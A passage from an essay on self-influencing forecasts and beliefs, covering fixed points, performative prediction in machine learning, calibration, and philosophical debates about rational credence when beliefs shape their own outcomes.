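so each correction multiplies the distance from the fixed point by s. A slope of 0.5 halves the distance. A slope of −0.5 also halves it, but moves the forecast to the other side each time. With a slope of −1 the forecast changes sides forever without getting closer, and with a slope of 2 the distance doubles.

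A curved reaction function behaves almost like a straight one close to a fixed point, with s equal to its slope there. The fixed point is attracting, like the woman's, if that slope is between −1 and 1. It is repelling, like the climber's at 0.5, if the slope is less than −1 or greater than 1. If the slope is exactly −1 or 1, the slope alone does not determine whether the fixed point is attracting.

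Repeated correction converges from every starting point if, for some number k below 1, any two forecasts a and b satisfy |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ k|a − b|. Mathematicians call such a function a *contraction*, and Banach's fixed-point theorem shows that it has exactly one fixed point. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, Banach's also provides a method for finding the fixed point.

A forecaster can do better by moving only part of the way toward the expected result each time. With f(c) = 1 − c, a first forecast of 0.3 would produce a result of 0.7, and moving halfway there gives 0.5 in one step. Moving halfway also works for the slope of −1.5. It does not help the climber, whose credence still drifts away from 0.5, though more slowly, because each correction is in the wrong direction.

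This is harder in a real election than on paper, because each election happens only once. A newspaper cannot publish a forecast, see the result and then try a corrected forecast on the same vote. Unless it already knows f, it has little chance of finding the fixed point.

### Models that change their own data

Banks and websites do get many tries, because their models make predictions about a steady stream of people. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues built a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

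A model in this sense is a rule that turns facts about a person, such as income, into a prediction. Training a model means choosing its settings so that it has the smallest average error, or *loss*, on some data. In ordinary machine learning the source of the data stays the same whichever model the bank uses. Perdomo and colleagues allowed each model to produce its own data, and this separates two ideas of a good model:

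- A *stable* model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it produces itself.
- An *optimal* model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that it would produce.

Retraining a stable model on the data that result from its use gives the same model back, so stability corresponds to a fixed point. An optimal model need not be stable. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In a simplified version, the chance of heads is f(x) = 0.475 + 0.25x when the forecaster announces x, and the loss is the squared difference between x and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The fixed point is about 0.633, with an average loss of 0.2322. If the forecaster announces 0.7, the chance of heads is only 0.65, but the average loss falls to 0.23, the lowest possible. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so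 easier to predict, which lowers the loss by more than the error in the forecast raises it. A forecaster whose pay depends on accuracy could therefore earn more by exaggerating.

There can also be an optimal forecast when no forecast is stable. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Every forecast is wrong, but one half is optimal because it has the smallest error.

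Perdomo and colleagues also proved when repeated retraining works. Their condition uses three quantities:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how much the data can change when the model changes. If two models' settings differ by a distance d, their data differ by at most εd. (The theory measures the difference between two sets of data by how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other.)
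- The number γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. A sharp curve makes the best model clear-cut.
- The number β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting model. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. When the model is a single probability and the loss is the squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1, which is the earlier requirement that the slope of f stay below 1 in absolute value.

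Perdomo and colleagues constructed cases in which retraining fails to converge when any one of the three assumptions is missing. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise states that convergence is not guaranteed without all three. Retraining may still converge when an assumption is missing.

Under somewhat different assumptions, all the stable and optimal models are within a distance of 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. A stable model is therefore nearly optimal if people hardly react, but the bound allows a large gap if they react strongly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which the only stable model has the highest loss of any model, when each is judged on the data that results from using it.

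A bank with such a model would see no sign that anything was wrong, because the data the model produces are never evidence against it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber for this reason. To learn how another model would do, the bank generally has to use it and see how people respond. The woman who crosses the stream four times in ten is in the same position.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey extensions of the theory to competing models, to people who react gradually, and to text or image generators trained partly on their own output. In each setting, retraining converges if the reactions are mild enough. Optimal models remain harder to find, because the loss can have several low points and comparing them may require trying them out. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, or fitting the data as they now are, from *steering*, or changing people's behavior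 to make it easier to predict. A company with many users can steer a great deal, so they treat steering as a question of power as well as of statistics.

### Forecasts that are right only on average

The convergence results do not cover sudden reactions, which are common. School counselors, for example, may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below some threshold. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is possible even then, in a certain sense of "accurate". Outcomes can depend on the forecast in any way, as long as they stay within fixed limits, and the forecaster does not need to know the reaction function in advance.

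The forecaster begins by making n forecasts, one after another. An algorithm chooses each forecasting rule in light of earlier results, in such a way that the errors tend to cancel out whatever happens. For every new case, the forecaster then picks one of those n rules at random and announces the number it gives. The resulting forecasts satisfy

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ α

for every c in a chosen collection of tests. Here E stands for the average, x for what the forecaster knows about the case, p for the forecast, y for the outcome and α for a small margin of error, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. A test c gives more weight to some cases than to others, for instance to students at one school. If c is 1 in every case, the condition requires only that the average forecast be close to the average outcome.

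This is *calibration* on average, and it does not make each forecast a fixed point. In Perdomo's example, the chance of an event is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher, so no forecast is correct. But a forecaster who chooses at random between 0.5 and a number just above it will be too low half the time and too high the other half, and the errors cancel.

Perdomo's errors are tiny, but errors like these can be large. Suppose the newspaper in the town with the contrarians tosses a coin to decide whether to announce 50 or 50.1 percent for Ruiz. She gets 65 percent of the vote if it announces 50, and 35 percent if it announces 50.1. Over many such elections, her result would average 50 percent and the forecast 50.05 percent, although every forecast would miss by about 15 points. Anyone who sorted the elections by forecast would notice this. Tests that vary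 continuously with the forecast do not reveal it, because they treat 50 and 50.1 almost alike.

So Perdomo's theorem answers Morgenstern only if being right on average is enough for a forecast. It is little help to the readers of one forecast about one election. A perfectly introspective person also couldn't use the method to choose her own credence in a self-refuting case, because once the coin had landed, she would know that her credence differed from the chance it produced.

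Perdomo himself warns that calibrated forecasts may be undesirable. In his example, a forecaster who stays near 0.5 has an average squared error of about 0.25, which is nearly the worst that any forecast could do there. Announcing 0 would reduce both the chance of the event and the average squared error to 0.01. He concludes that a good predictor has to steer events as well as match them. That standard is troubling for an election, because announcing 1 would raise the chance to 0.99 and give the same small error as announcing 0. A newspaper in that position could not choose between the two results based on accuracy, so it would have to pick the winner on some other ground.

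## A mind reader who sets the chance by your credence

If a newspaper's forecast would be right whichever winner it announced, the newspaper has to choose a forecast on some ground other than accuracy. A person can face the same choice about her own credences. Reaber studies this choice with his mind reader example, which leaves no uncertainty about how the belief affects the fact.

Suppose the mind reader will measure Ruth's credence c in some claim A at time t and then set the chance of A to f(c). A could be the claim that the mind reader will snap her fingers shortly afterwards, at time u. Ruth is certain of all this, including what f is. Unlike a real jumper, who can only guess how confidence affects her jump, Ruth knows how her credence affects the chance of A. Any remaining difficulty must therefore come from the standards for rational belief.

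### Why the credence has to be a fixed point

If Ruth's credence is not a fixed point of f, she has one credence in A while knowing that it gives A a different chance. Reaber thinks this informal argument is enough, but he also gives a formal one. Let P(A) be Ruth's credence in A at t, let c be its value, and read the vertical bar as "given". The argument has four lines:

1. P(A) = P(A | P(A) = c)
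2. = P(A | the chance of A at u is f(c), and P(A) = c)
3. = f(c)
4. = f(P(A))

Line 1 assumes that Ruth has perfect introspection and knows what time it is. She is therefore certain that her credence in A at t is c, and supposing something she is already certain of does not change her credences. If she knew her present credence but thought t might have passed, she could not be certain what the mind reader had measured.

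Line 2 relies on her knowledge of the set-up. She is certain that if her credence is c, the chance of A will be f(c), so adding this to the supposition changes nothing either.

Line 3 uses the Principal Principle. It applies because everything Ruth supposes concerns history up to u, including the chances at u, and none of it is more direct evidence of whether A comes true. Line 4 puts P(A) back in place of c.

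Reaber later drops the assumption of perfect introspection. Ruth's credence then has to equal the chance she expects, averaged over the credences she thinks she might have. Suppose f is the function for the woman at the stream, f(c) = 0.2 + 0.5c, and Ruth's credence is 0.45 but she is sure it is 0.5. She expects a chance of 0.45, which matches her credence, but the actual chance is 0.425. A person who slightly misjudges her own credence can therefore miss the fixed point by a little without being able to notice.

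### What conditionalization recommends

When f has several fixed points, the derivation does not solve the selection problem. With the Alpine climber's function, for instance, Ruth could have a credence of 0, 0.5 or 1.

On the standard Bayesian account, rational credences change only by conditionalization on evidence, so Ruth should end up at whichever fixed point she reaches by conditionalizing. Reaber calls this answer "strangely uninformative". Let E be the news that she is in this set-up. Her earlier credence in A given E depended on what she thought her credence at t would be if she heard E. If she expected to become certain that A was true, conditionalizing makes her certain of that, and likewise if she expected to become certain that A was false. The rule doesn't determine which of these she should have expected.

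Reaber also argues that the answer is sometimes wrong. Take a function with several fixed points, all between 0.45 and 0.55, and let f(0) be 0.9. Before she hears E, Ruth has a low opinion of her own reasoning. She is 99 percent confident that she would react to E by irrationally dropping her credence in A to 0 and leaving it there until t. In that case the chance of A would be 0.9. In the remaining 1 percent of cases she expects a chance of about 0.5. Her credence in A given E should therefore be

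0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.896.

Now she hears E. If she conditionalizes, her credence in A becomes 0.896. But she is almost certain that if she reacts rationally to E, she will remain rational until t, and her credence at t will be a fixed point. So if 0.896 were the rational credence, she would hold it while almost certain that the chance of A would be between 0.45 and 0.55, which would violate the Principal Principle. The figure of 0.896 is a poor guide for someone trying to react rationally, because it was a good estimate of what would happen to someone who reacted irrationally.

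One might blame Ruth's self-doubt for this. Briggs distinguishes self-doubt, in which an agent suspects that her beliefs are incoherent, from actual incoherence, and offers a correction for self-doubt called Distorted Reflection. It says that an agent's credence in A, supposing that her later credence in A will be r, should be r − D. Here D is the amount by which she expects r to exceed the credence her evidence would support. For example, someone about to take a drug that makes people believe they can fly should subtract nearly all of the confidence she expects to have.

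The formula follows from the laws of probability, so it holds for Ruth too. If she supposes that her later credence will be 0, her credence in A should be 0.9, so D is −0.9. But D no longer measures a failure to weigh evidence properly, because most of A's high chance is an effect of the pessimism that D is meant to correct for. The formula also concerns what Ruth should think now about her later credence, not how she should react when E arrives.

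### Evidence that includes the reaction to it

Reaber considers a defense of the standard account, namely that a rational agent can conditionalize only on a proposition complete enough to count as everything she has learned. The defender might require E to be true exactly when Ruth receives it, and might also require that E entail that she conditionalizes on it. Ruth's news about the mind reader fails this last requirement, since she thought it likely that she would hear the news without conditionalizing on it.

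Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, gives independent support for requiring that E be true exactly when she receives it. Schoenfield considers someone about to turn on a radio who might learn that it is raining in Singapore. It could be raining there without her learning it, because she might hear only static. Schoenfield proves that conditionalizing on what one learns is guaranteed to maximize expected accuracy only for an agent who is certain that each thing she might learn is true if and only if she learns it. Other agents do best to conditionalize on the fact that they learned it. So the listener should conditionalize on having learned that it is raining, not on the proposition that it is raining.

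This repair does not help Ruth. Reaber's example already assumes that she is almost certain that E is true if and only if she receives it, and conditionalizing on "I have received E" gives much the same 0.896. The defense needs the further requirement that the evidence specify how she reacts, and Schoenfield's argument gives no support to that. Schoenfield describes learning as having two stages. The world first "flings" some information at the agent, and she then revises her beliefs in response. Ruth's reaction belongs to the revision, so the defender would have to count the result of the revision as part of what the world flung at her. (Schoenfield's proof also leaves self-influence aside, because it gives each possible state of the world the same probability whatever credences the agent goes on to adopt.)

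Reaber replies that the defense makes conditionalization circular. If Ruth can conditionalize only on a proposition that already specifies her reaction, she has to know her new credences before she can use the rule to work them out. The rule could still be a *constraint*. Perhaps a change of belief is rational only if we can represent it afterwards as conditionalization on something, which might be the outcome of the change itself. But it would not follow that Ruth must reach her new credences by conditionalizing.

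### How much the constraint rules out

Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, worked out when such a representation exists. He allows the agent to conditionalize on a proposition she has no access to, even one that exists only in the mathematics. For a single change of belief, he builds on a theorem of Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. If there are finitely many possibilities, we can represent the change as conditionalization as long as no possibility goes from a credence of 0 to a positive credence. Almost any change meets this condition. If Ruth's credence drops from 0.7 to 0.02 for no reason, some imaginary piece of evidence would account for it.

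Huttegger gets a stronger condition by looking at all the credences the agent might move to. We can represent the whole range of possible changes as learning if and only if her earlier credences are a weighted average of the possible later ones. For a single claim, her earlier credence must lie between the lowest and highest she might end up with.

This has some force when there is one fixed point. Suppose the woman at the stream has a credence of 0.9 and is bound to move to 0.4 before she jumps. Since 0.4 is the only credence she can end up with, a weighted average of her possible later credences must be 0.4, not 0.9, so we cannot represent her move as the result of learning something. Huttegger takes the lack of such a representation, at least to a first approximation, as a sign that a change of belief is irrational. But she would be worse off staying at 0.9. Her mistake was to have that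 credence when she was bound to end up at 0.4, and the move corrects it.

The condition is much less restrictive when there are several fixed points. Suppose Ruth faces the climber's function and will end up certain that A is true or certain that it is false. If her earlier credence is 0.7, the condition holds, because 0.7 is the average of 1 and 0 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. It holds whichever of the two she moves to, so it gives her no reason to prefer either. Huttegger treats the condition as necessary for genuine learning and accepts that the propositions in the representation may be mathematical artifacts.

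In Ruth's case, the obvious candidate for the proposition is "my credence at t is 1". Reaber describes a change of this kind, which he calls *spontaneous*. Ruth's credence is 0.7 until t and jumps to 1 at t. She can be rational before t because she does not yet know what her credence at t will be. As far as Reaber can see, she can also be rational at t, because 1 is a fixed point. One can represent the jump as conditionalization on "my credence at t is 1", but Ruth did not reach 1 by learning this proposition, because it became true only when her credence reached 1.

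Reaber admits he has no decisive argument that such a jump is rational, and many philosophers think a rational belief has to rest on evidence one already has. His best argument is that Ruth is certain to be irrational at t unless she jumps, so a standard that forbade her to jump would leave her no way to be rational. It is also hard to see what such a standard would achieve, since it would make her beliefs neither truer nor more reliable.

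He has another objection to conditionalization that does not depend on self-influence. Suppose the right response to some evidence would be for a woman to become nearly certain that her partner is unfaithful. She might be certain beforehand that she would respond correctly to that evidence without knowing what the correct response was. Her earlier credence in the infidelity, given the evidence, could then be fairly low. When the evidence came in, she would be right to become nearly certain, but conditionalization would require her to adopt that fairly low credence. So the rule has trouble whenever people are unsure how they ought to react to evidence, and self-influence makes the trouble worse because their reaction can change the facts.

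### Rules for choosing between fixed points

If conditionalization does not select a fixed point, evidence might still do so in some other way. Reisner's *Leaps of Knowledge* tests this with full beliefs. A flawless mind-reading machine will display the number n/2 + 1, where n is the number Alice believes it will display. If she believes it will display 100, she can work out that it will display 51. If she then believes it will display 51, it will display 26.5. Further revisions bring her closer to 2, the only number she could correctly believe it will display.

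Even here it is hard to say what evidence Alice has for 2. She knows that the machine will display 2 if she believes that it will, but this gives her no reason to think that she will believe it. On a more generous view of evidence, a belief has support if every alternative would be false, which gives the right answer in this game. Reisner then changes the machine so that it displays n/2 − 1 whenever n is negative. Now −2 is a second fixed point, so neither belief has this kind of support, because the other would also be true if Alice held it. She is like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equal bales of hay.

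If Alice has no belief, the machine will display 16. Correcting her belief step by step from there would take her to 9, then 5.5, and on toward 2. If the default had been −16, the same procedure would have taken her toward −2. So step-by-step correction favors one fixed point, but only because of where she happened to start.

An agent's starting beliefs can harm them. Reisner describes Robert, who has an illness from which people recover if and only if they believe that they will. Robert has never thought about the matter when his doctor explains this, so he does not yet believe that he will recover. This gives him strong evidence that he won't, and he comes to believe that he won't, which makes it true. Following the evidence has led him to the worse of two fixed points, and the evidence now supports staying there.

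Reaber considers rules that would select a fixed point directly. One is to adopt the fixed point closest to 1/2, and another is to adopt the one farthest from 1/2. If f is continuous, a closest and a farthest fixed point always exist. (Considerations of accuracy favor the farthest, though Reaber finds it implausible that rationality requires extreme credences.)

His main objection is that such rules are incomplete. If the only fixed points are 0.3 and 0.7, they are equally far from 1/2, so both rules leave a tie. For the climber, the farthest fixed points, 0 and 1, are also tied, and the closest, 0.5, is repelling.

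Taking the higher credence is a natural way to break ties, but the result depends on whether the climber asks about landing or falling, and a good rule should not depend on that. Every credence in A comes with a credence in its negation, and the mind reader's procedure can be described equivalently in terms of either. The climber becomes certain of landing if he takes the higher credence that he will land, and certain of falling if he takes the higher credence that he will fall.

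The rules may also conflict with learning from experience. Suppose Ruth has been in many set-ups like this one and has always ended up at the fixed point closest to 1/2. Before t, she should expect to do so again, and her credence in A should be near that fixed point. It seems reasonable for her to keep that credence at t, even if the rule is to choose the fixed point farthest from 1/2.

This suggests that habit should decide. Reaber finds the argument weak, because a parallel one would excuse people who habitually miss every fixed point. If Ruth had always ended up with a credence that did not match the resulting chance, she should expect to do so again, and it would seem that she could rationally carry on. But only the habit of missing fixed points conflicts with the four-line derivation. Suppose that with f(c) = 0.2 + 0.5c she has always had a credence of 0.9 at t. Before t, she should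 expect a chance of 0.65, so her credence in A should be 0.65. If she keeps that credence at t, the chance will be 0.525, a mismatch that the derivation rules out. Habit could therefore select among the fixed points without justifying a credence that is not one, though it would still give no guidance to someone facing her first mind reader.

Other proposals appeal to reasons other than evidence. Antill (2016) argues that when a belief is self-fulfilling, people ought to believe whatever would be best if true. That would save Robert and the climber, but it would not help Ruth if she did not care whether the mind reader snapped her fingers. Reisner suggests more cautiously that if people can choose what to believe at all, Alice could choose −2 to win a prize, since she would be right either way. He is less sure about Robert, who would have to override evidence he already has.

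Reaber suspects that there is no informative rule to find and that rationality permits any of the fixed points, but he does not think his arguments establish this.

### A fixed point that does not last

Reaber also considers a mind reader who measures Ruth's credence twice, at t₁ and t₂. If her credence in A is x at t₁ and y at t₂, the mind reader sets the chance of A to f(x, y). A fixed point is now a number x with f(x, x) = x, so someone who has this credence at both times is right about the chance of A. If f is continuous, Brouwer's theorem again shows that there is at least one fixed point.

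Let f(x, y) = |x − y|, so that the chance of A is the distance between Ruth's credence x at t₁ and her credence y at t₂. If she has the same credence both times, the chance is 0, so the only fixed point is 0. But if her credence at t₁ is 0, the chance is |0 − y| = y. If her credence at t₂ is 0.6, for example, the chance is 0.6. Every credence at t₂ is therefore a fixed point, and nothing about the set-up keeps her at 0.

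If Ruth expects at t₁ to have a credence of 0.6 at t₂, she should expect the chance of A to be 0.6, so she can't rationally have a credence of 0 at t₁. Reaber calls such a fixed point *self-undermining*. It would be right if she kept it, but having it allows her to move to another credence that would also be right. If she expects to move, her original credence is wrong from the beginning.

Only a credence of 0 in A could be rational for her at t₁. If she starts with some credence x above 0, then at t₂ she will need a credence y with |x − y| = y, and the only solution is x/2. The chance of A will then also be x/2, which is not what she believed at t₁. Even a credence of 0 is rational only if she is certain of still having it at t₂. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that she will drift from 0 to 0.6, her credence at t₁ should be 0.06. But if it were 0.06, her rational credence at t₂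 would be 0.03, and the chance of A would also be 0.03.

A rule for choosing among fixed points can guarantee this failure. Suppose Ruth knows that she will take the fixed point closest to 0.5. If she starts at 0, every credence will be a fixed point at t₂, so she will move to 0.5 and the chance of A will be 0.5. Starting at 0 is therefore irrational, and so is starting anywhere else. A rule of keeping her credence as long as it remains a fixed point would avoid the problem, provided she was certain to follow it. We would miss this advantage of persistence if we considered only a single time.

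Reaber notes that the fixed point in this example is at the very edge of the range, which might look suspicious, but says that a fixed point need not be there. One function that avoids the edge is f(x, y) = y + 0.25 − 0.5x, kept between 0 and 1. Its only fixed point is 0.5, and if Ruth has that credence at t₁, the chance of A equals whatever credence she has at t₂. Her credence at t₁ can then be rational even if she is unsure what her credence at t₂ will be. It is rational if she thinks she is equally likely to move to 0.3 or to 0.7, because the average is still 0.5, but not if she expects to move to 0.7.

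Continuity guaranteed that the newspaper could publish a correct forecast because the forecast stayed in print, but Ruth can change her mind at t₂, so continuity does not guarantee that she has a rational credence at t₁. Reaber thinks such cases would be more troubling than those with no fixed point, which require a discontinuous function.

### The Guessing Game

All of these examples use a mind reader with extraordinary powers and a subject who knows herself perfectly, but Reaber's "Guessing Game" needs neither. At some time after t, someone will ask Ruth whether she thinks her credence in A at t was more likely to have been at most 1/2 or above 1/2. If she answers "at most 1/2", the questioner will make the chance of A about 0.9. If she answers "above 1/2", says that the two are equally likely, or avoids the question, the questioner will make it about 0.1. Ruth intends to answer truthfully.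 She has no clock, but by the time of the question she will be certain that t has passed.

She cannot keep a low credence, because she would eventually realize that her credence at t had been low and that she was going to say so, which would make the chance of A high. Nor can she keep a high credence, because her honest answer would then make the chance low. Her only hope is to have a credence of about 1/2 as t approaches, with her answer still open. If she regards the two straight answers as equally likely, she expects the chance to be the average of 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.5.

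Later she will know what she is going to say, or at least what she has said, and her credence will then have to move to about 0.9 or 0.1. Once she has heard her own answer, this change is ordinary learning. It is much less clear what should lead her to one answer or the other. She might learn something about her credence at t by introspection, but she might not, and she might know in advance that she won't.

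Suppose she foresees that she will be unable to tell and will honestly say "equally likely". She should then expect a chance of about 0.1, so her credence at t should be about 0.1. But then she would later know that her credence had been low and would say so, which would make the chance 0.9. To be rational, she has to expect to favor one answer without knowing which, and she may have no reason to expect that.

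The game combines the problem of two measurements with abilities that ordinary people have. The measuring instrument is Ruth's own honest report, which can be inexact. A vague sense of whether she was confident is enough to cause the problem. With |x − y|, she could be rational throughout by keeping her initial credence, but she cannot rationally do that in the Guessing Game, where her credence has to change even if she has no evidence that would change it. Reaber worries that people much like us could therefore be in a situation where nothing they believe is rational. He mentions one possible way out, which is for Ruth to answer in such a funny voice that she cannot tell whether the questioner will count it as a straight answer. Her credence might then stay at 1/2. But he doubts rationality could require this of her, because its standards here apply to what people believe and not to how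 they talk.

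## A prisoner whose fate depends on what you expect

Ruth usually had only a few fixed points to choose from, but Reaber also describes a case in which every credence is a fixed point. The king of Mars has captured a woman and made her his "advisor". Each morning he sends her the file of a prisoner whose fate he will settle that day. After she reads it, he learns her credence that the prisoner will die, either from the court mind reader or, if he knows she is honest, by asking her. He then sets the chance of execution equal to her credence.

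The reaction function is therefore f(c) = c. If her credence is 0.2, the chance is 0.2, and if she is certain that the prisoner will die, he will. The file describes the prisoner's history, but it helps predict what will happen to him only through its effect on her credence.

Experience cannot help her either. If her credence in execution is 0.3 every day, the king will execute about 30 percent of the prisoners, and 0.3 will seem to have been right. An advisor who is always certain of release will also have a perfect record, because every prisoner will live.

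### Predicting or deciding

An advisor who wants a prisoner to live should hope to become certain that he will. Reaber doubts that a new advisor could make her credences match her wishes, though she might count as rational if she did. He suggests that after many days she might start to see herself as deciding each prisoner's fate as she looks at the file. He asks whether she would be right, and whether she would also be choosing what to believe.

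Reaber compares the advisor to someone with a television remote, who can press 7 and so come to believe that she will be watching channel seven. Everyone would call this belief rational, because she acts first and the belief rests on what she has done. The advisor seems to reach her belief without any such action. But if the king asks for her credence, she acts by answering, and her answer settles the chance. Reaber leaves open whether any important difference then remains. One does seem to, because an honest advisor must have her credence before she reports it, whereas the viewer can press the button before she believes anything about channel seven.

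### Intentions as beliefs

The idea that a person can know what will happen by deciding it comes partly from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). According to Holmen's *Ethics and the Nature of Action* (2011), Anscombe picked out intentional actions by two marks. We can ask the agent "Why are you doing that?" and expect a reason, and the agent knows "without observation" that she is doing it. For example, a woman walking to the shop to buy butter does not have to watch her feet to know that she is walking there.

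David Velleman offered an explanation of this knowledge in *Practical Reflection* (1989). He thought an intention is simply a belief about what one will do. *Velleman on Intention* (Holton 2009) gives Velleman's definition of an intention as an expectation that makes itself true, arises from a desire for it to come true, and represents itself as being of this kind. The desire requirement excludes cases like an insomniac whose expectation of lying awake keeps him awake. Even if he realizes this, he does not intend to stay awake. If he had formed the expectation because he wanted to stay awake, it would be much more natural to call it an intention.

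Velleman also explained how an expectation could move someone to act: people want to know what they are doing, and they can satisfy this desire by doing what they expect to do. The shopper expects to buy butter, so she buys it. Langton (2004), in *Intention as Faith*, objects that she would say no if asked whether she had put the butter in her basket in order to know what she was doing. Velleman compared the desire to the aim of not hurting oneself while moving about, which guides people without their thinking of it. But people readily admit to that aim once someone mentions it. Langton argues that, on Velleman's theory, everyone who intends anything is mistaken about why they act.

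If Velleman is right, the advisor's position is less strange than it looks. Her expectation brings about its own truth as the shopper's does, except that the king carries it out instead of her own body. (Some designs for artificial agents use a similar idea, with motors that carry out the agent's predictions.)

Much the same puzzle arises even if we reject Velleman's definition. Clark argues in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* that intending to do something always involves believing that one will do it, although the belief is not part of the intention. Anyone who accepts this still has to explain how a person who makes a decision comes to have that belief.

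### Believing before the evidence is in

Velleman accepted that people form these expectations without prior evidence. *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief* (Antill 2016) reconstructs his defense. Rules about evidence are supposed to help people reach the truth, so they should not forbid a belief that someone knows would be true if she formed it. Such a person is, in Velleman's phrase, running toward the evidence, because her belief will supply it. If she would be right either way, she may expect whichever outcome she prefers, which Velleman called "epistemic freedom".

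Bernard Williams argued that nobody can knowingly believe at will, because to believe something is to take it to be true, and a person could not do this if she knew she had acquired the belief without regard to its truth. Barbara Winters pointed out that even if nobody can keep a belief while knowing that nothing supports it, it does not follow that evidence must have produced the belief. Velleman's believer forms her belief because she prefers it, and keeps it because of the evidence she has from then on.

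Paul Grice's 1971 objection concerns the moment the belief is formed. Suppose whether he goes to London depends on whether he accepts that he will go. Satisfactory evidence that he will go must then include the fact that he accepts it. Other people could rely on this evidence, but he could not use it to reach his conclusion, because he would already have to have reached it.

The same reasoning would keep the advisor at her current credence. If her credence is 0.5 and she expects it to stay there, her evidence supports 0.5. A credence of 0 would also be right if she had it, but she does not have it yet. A captive who began undecided would therefore have to remain undecided, and about half the prisoners would die.

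Holton reports two of Langton's worries about Velleman's view and illustrates them with a box containing a card that is whatever color a person believes it to be. The first is whether anyone could form a belief about the card's color just from knowing this. The second is whether anyone should, since beliefs are supposed to fit the world, and here the world fits the belief.

Holmen locates the mistake more exactly, in forming a new belief when one's evidence has not changed, even if the belief may be well supported once one has it. Yet people constantly decide what to do without first gathering evidence that they will do it. If intentions were beliefs, these ordinary decisions would be as reckless as the leap of faith that James recommended to his climber. Holmen takes this as a reason to deny that intentions are beliefs.

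Reaber lists Langton, Cian Dorr, Kieran Setiya and Sarah Paul among the philosophers whose opinions conflict with Velleman's. They do not all have the same alternative in mind:

- Dorr's concern is wishful thinking. In a debate about the nature of moral opinions, he argued that a change in someone's feelings could not justify a new belief about the world.
- Setiya agrees with Velleman that intentions are beliefs, and he exempts them from the usual demand for evidence. But he ties the exemption to knowing how to do the thing in question. This covers buying butter, but it would not obviously cover the advisor, who has no skill at executing or releasing anyone.
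- Paul thinks that people infer what they will do from their knowledge of what they intend. On her view the decision comes first and provides the evidence, so the belief that follows is an ordinary prediction.

Velleman replies that his critics have generalized from ordinary subjects. Anyone who forms a belief about an eclipse without evidence will be right only by luck, so it makes sense to insist on evidence first. The advisor doesn't need luck, because her credence will match the chance whatever credence she adopts. Reaber complains that neither side has offered many arguments, but Velleman's reply does require the critics to explain what insisting on evidence first would protect her from.

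Antill attempts such an explanation while rejecting Grice's objection. In his example, a millionaire will give a woman a million dollars if she believes she will be a millionaire. Grice's reasoning seems to show that she should expect to stay poor, since she does not yet have the belief. Antill replies that this treats deliberation as a function whose inputs are fixed before it starts. She is still settling what she will believe, so that is not among the inputs. To find out whether she will be rich, she has to ask whether she believes she will be. But people usually find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true, so this takes her back to the original question. Antill concludes that her evidence does not support belief, disbelief or even suspending judgment.

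Antill also thinks that Velleman fails to distinguish two things that evidence can show. The offer shows that whichever belief she forms will be true, but not whether she will be rich. Evidence normally shows both together, so the difference is easy to miss. But Antill argues that a person deliberating about what to believe needs to settle whether the thing itself is true. Knowing that she will be right doesn't settle that, and neither does her preference for one belief.

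Antill's own solution depends on the kind of preference involved. Suppose a guard offers the advisor a better cell if she becomes confident that today's prisoner will die. The offer gives her a *pragmatic* reason, which shows only that having the belief would be good. If the file suggests that the prisoner is innocent, she has an *optimistic* reason to believe that he will live, because it would be good for that belief to be true. Antill argues that when someone controls an outcome, she can properly settle what will be true by deciding what is to be true, and that optimistic reasons are the right basis for that decision. On his account, the advisor should read the file as a judge would and ignore the guard's offer.

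### Changing one's mind without new evidence

Reaber thinks the change itself can be *spontaneous*, like Ruth's jump to certainty at the moment of measurement. A spontaneous change originates with the person, so he distinguishes it from a change in a mind that might somehow be attuned to the world directly, without going through experience. The world would still be the source of that change.

The advisor can change her mind in this way without ever violating the Principal Principle. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to end up certain of execution or certain of release. The chance of execution will then be 1 or 0, so her credence in execution beforehand should be 0.5. If she becomes certain of release, her new credence of 0 also matches the chance. Reflection, which caused trouble for the woman at the stream, holds too, because supposing that the advisor's later credence will be 0.8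 means supposing that the chance will be 0.8.

Only one of Reaber's two arguments for allowing Ruth's jump supports the advisor's change of mind. The argument that Ruth had to jump to avoid being irrational doesn't apply to the advisor, who is already at a fixed point before she changes her mind. The other argument, that banning such changes wouldn't improve accuracy, does apply, because her credence equals the chance both before and after the change. But this shows only that the change doesn't make her less accurate, and her critics may think that a rational change needs something in its favor.

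A spontaneous change can also happen earlier. Suppose the king will measure the advisor's credence at noon. At eleven, she might become certain of release. Reaber thinks this can be rational if she has good reason to expect her credence to stay the same for the next hour, for instance because it always has before. So she needs ordinary evidence that her credence will hold steady, even if she had none for the change itself.

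Reaber suggests that deciding may work in a similar way. When a woman decides to go to the shop, she typically comes to believe at the same moment that she will go, so it is awkward to treat her decision as evidence that the belief responds to. For this reason, followers of Anscombe may have to accept spontaneous changes in belief, at least where people act on the spur of the moment and still know what they are doing. But Reaber also points out that if the advisor could not predict which way her credence would go, the change may seem like something that happened to her, and so unlike a decision.

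### Whether only evidence gives reasons to believe

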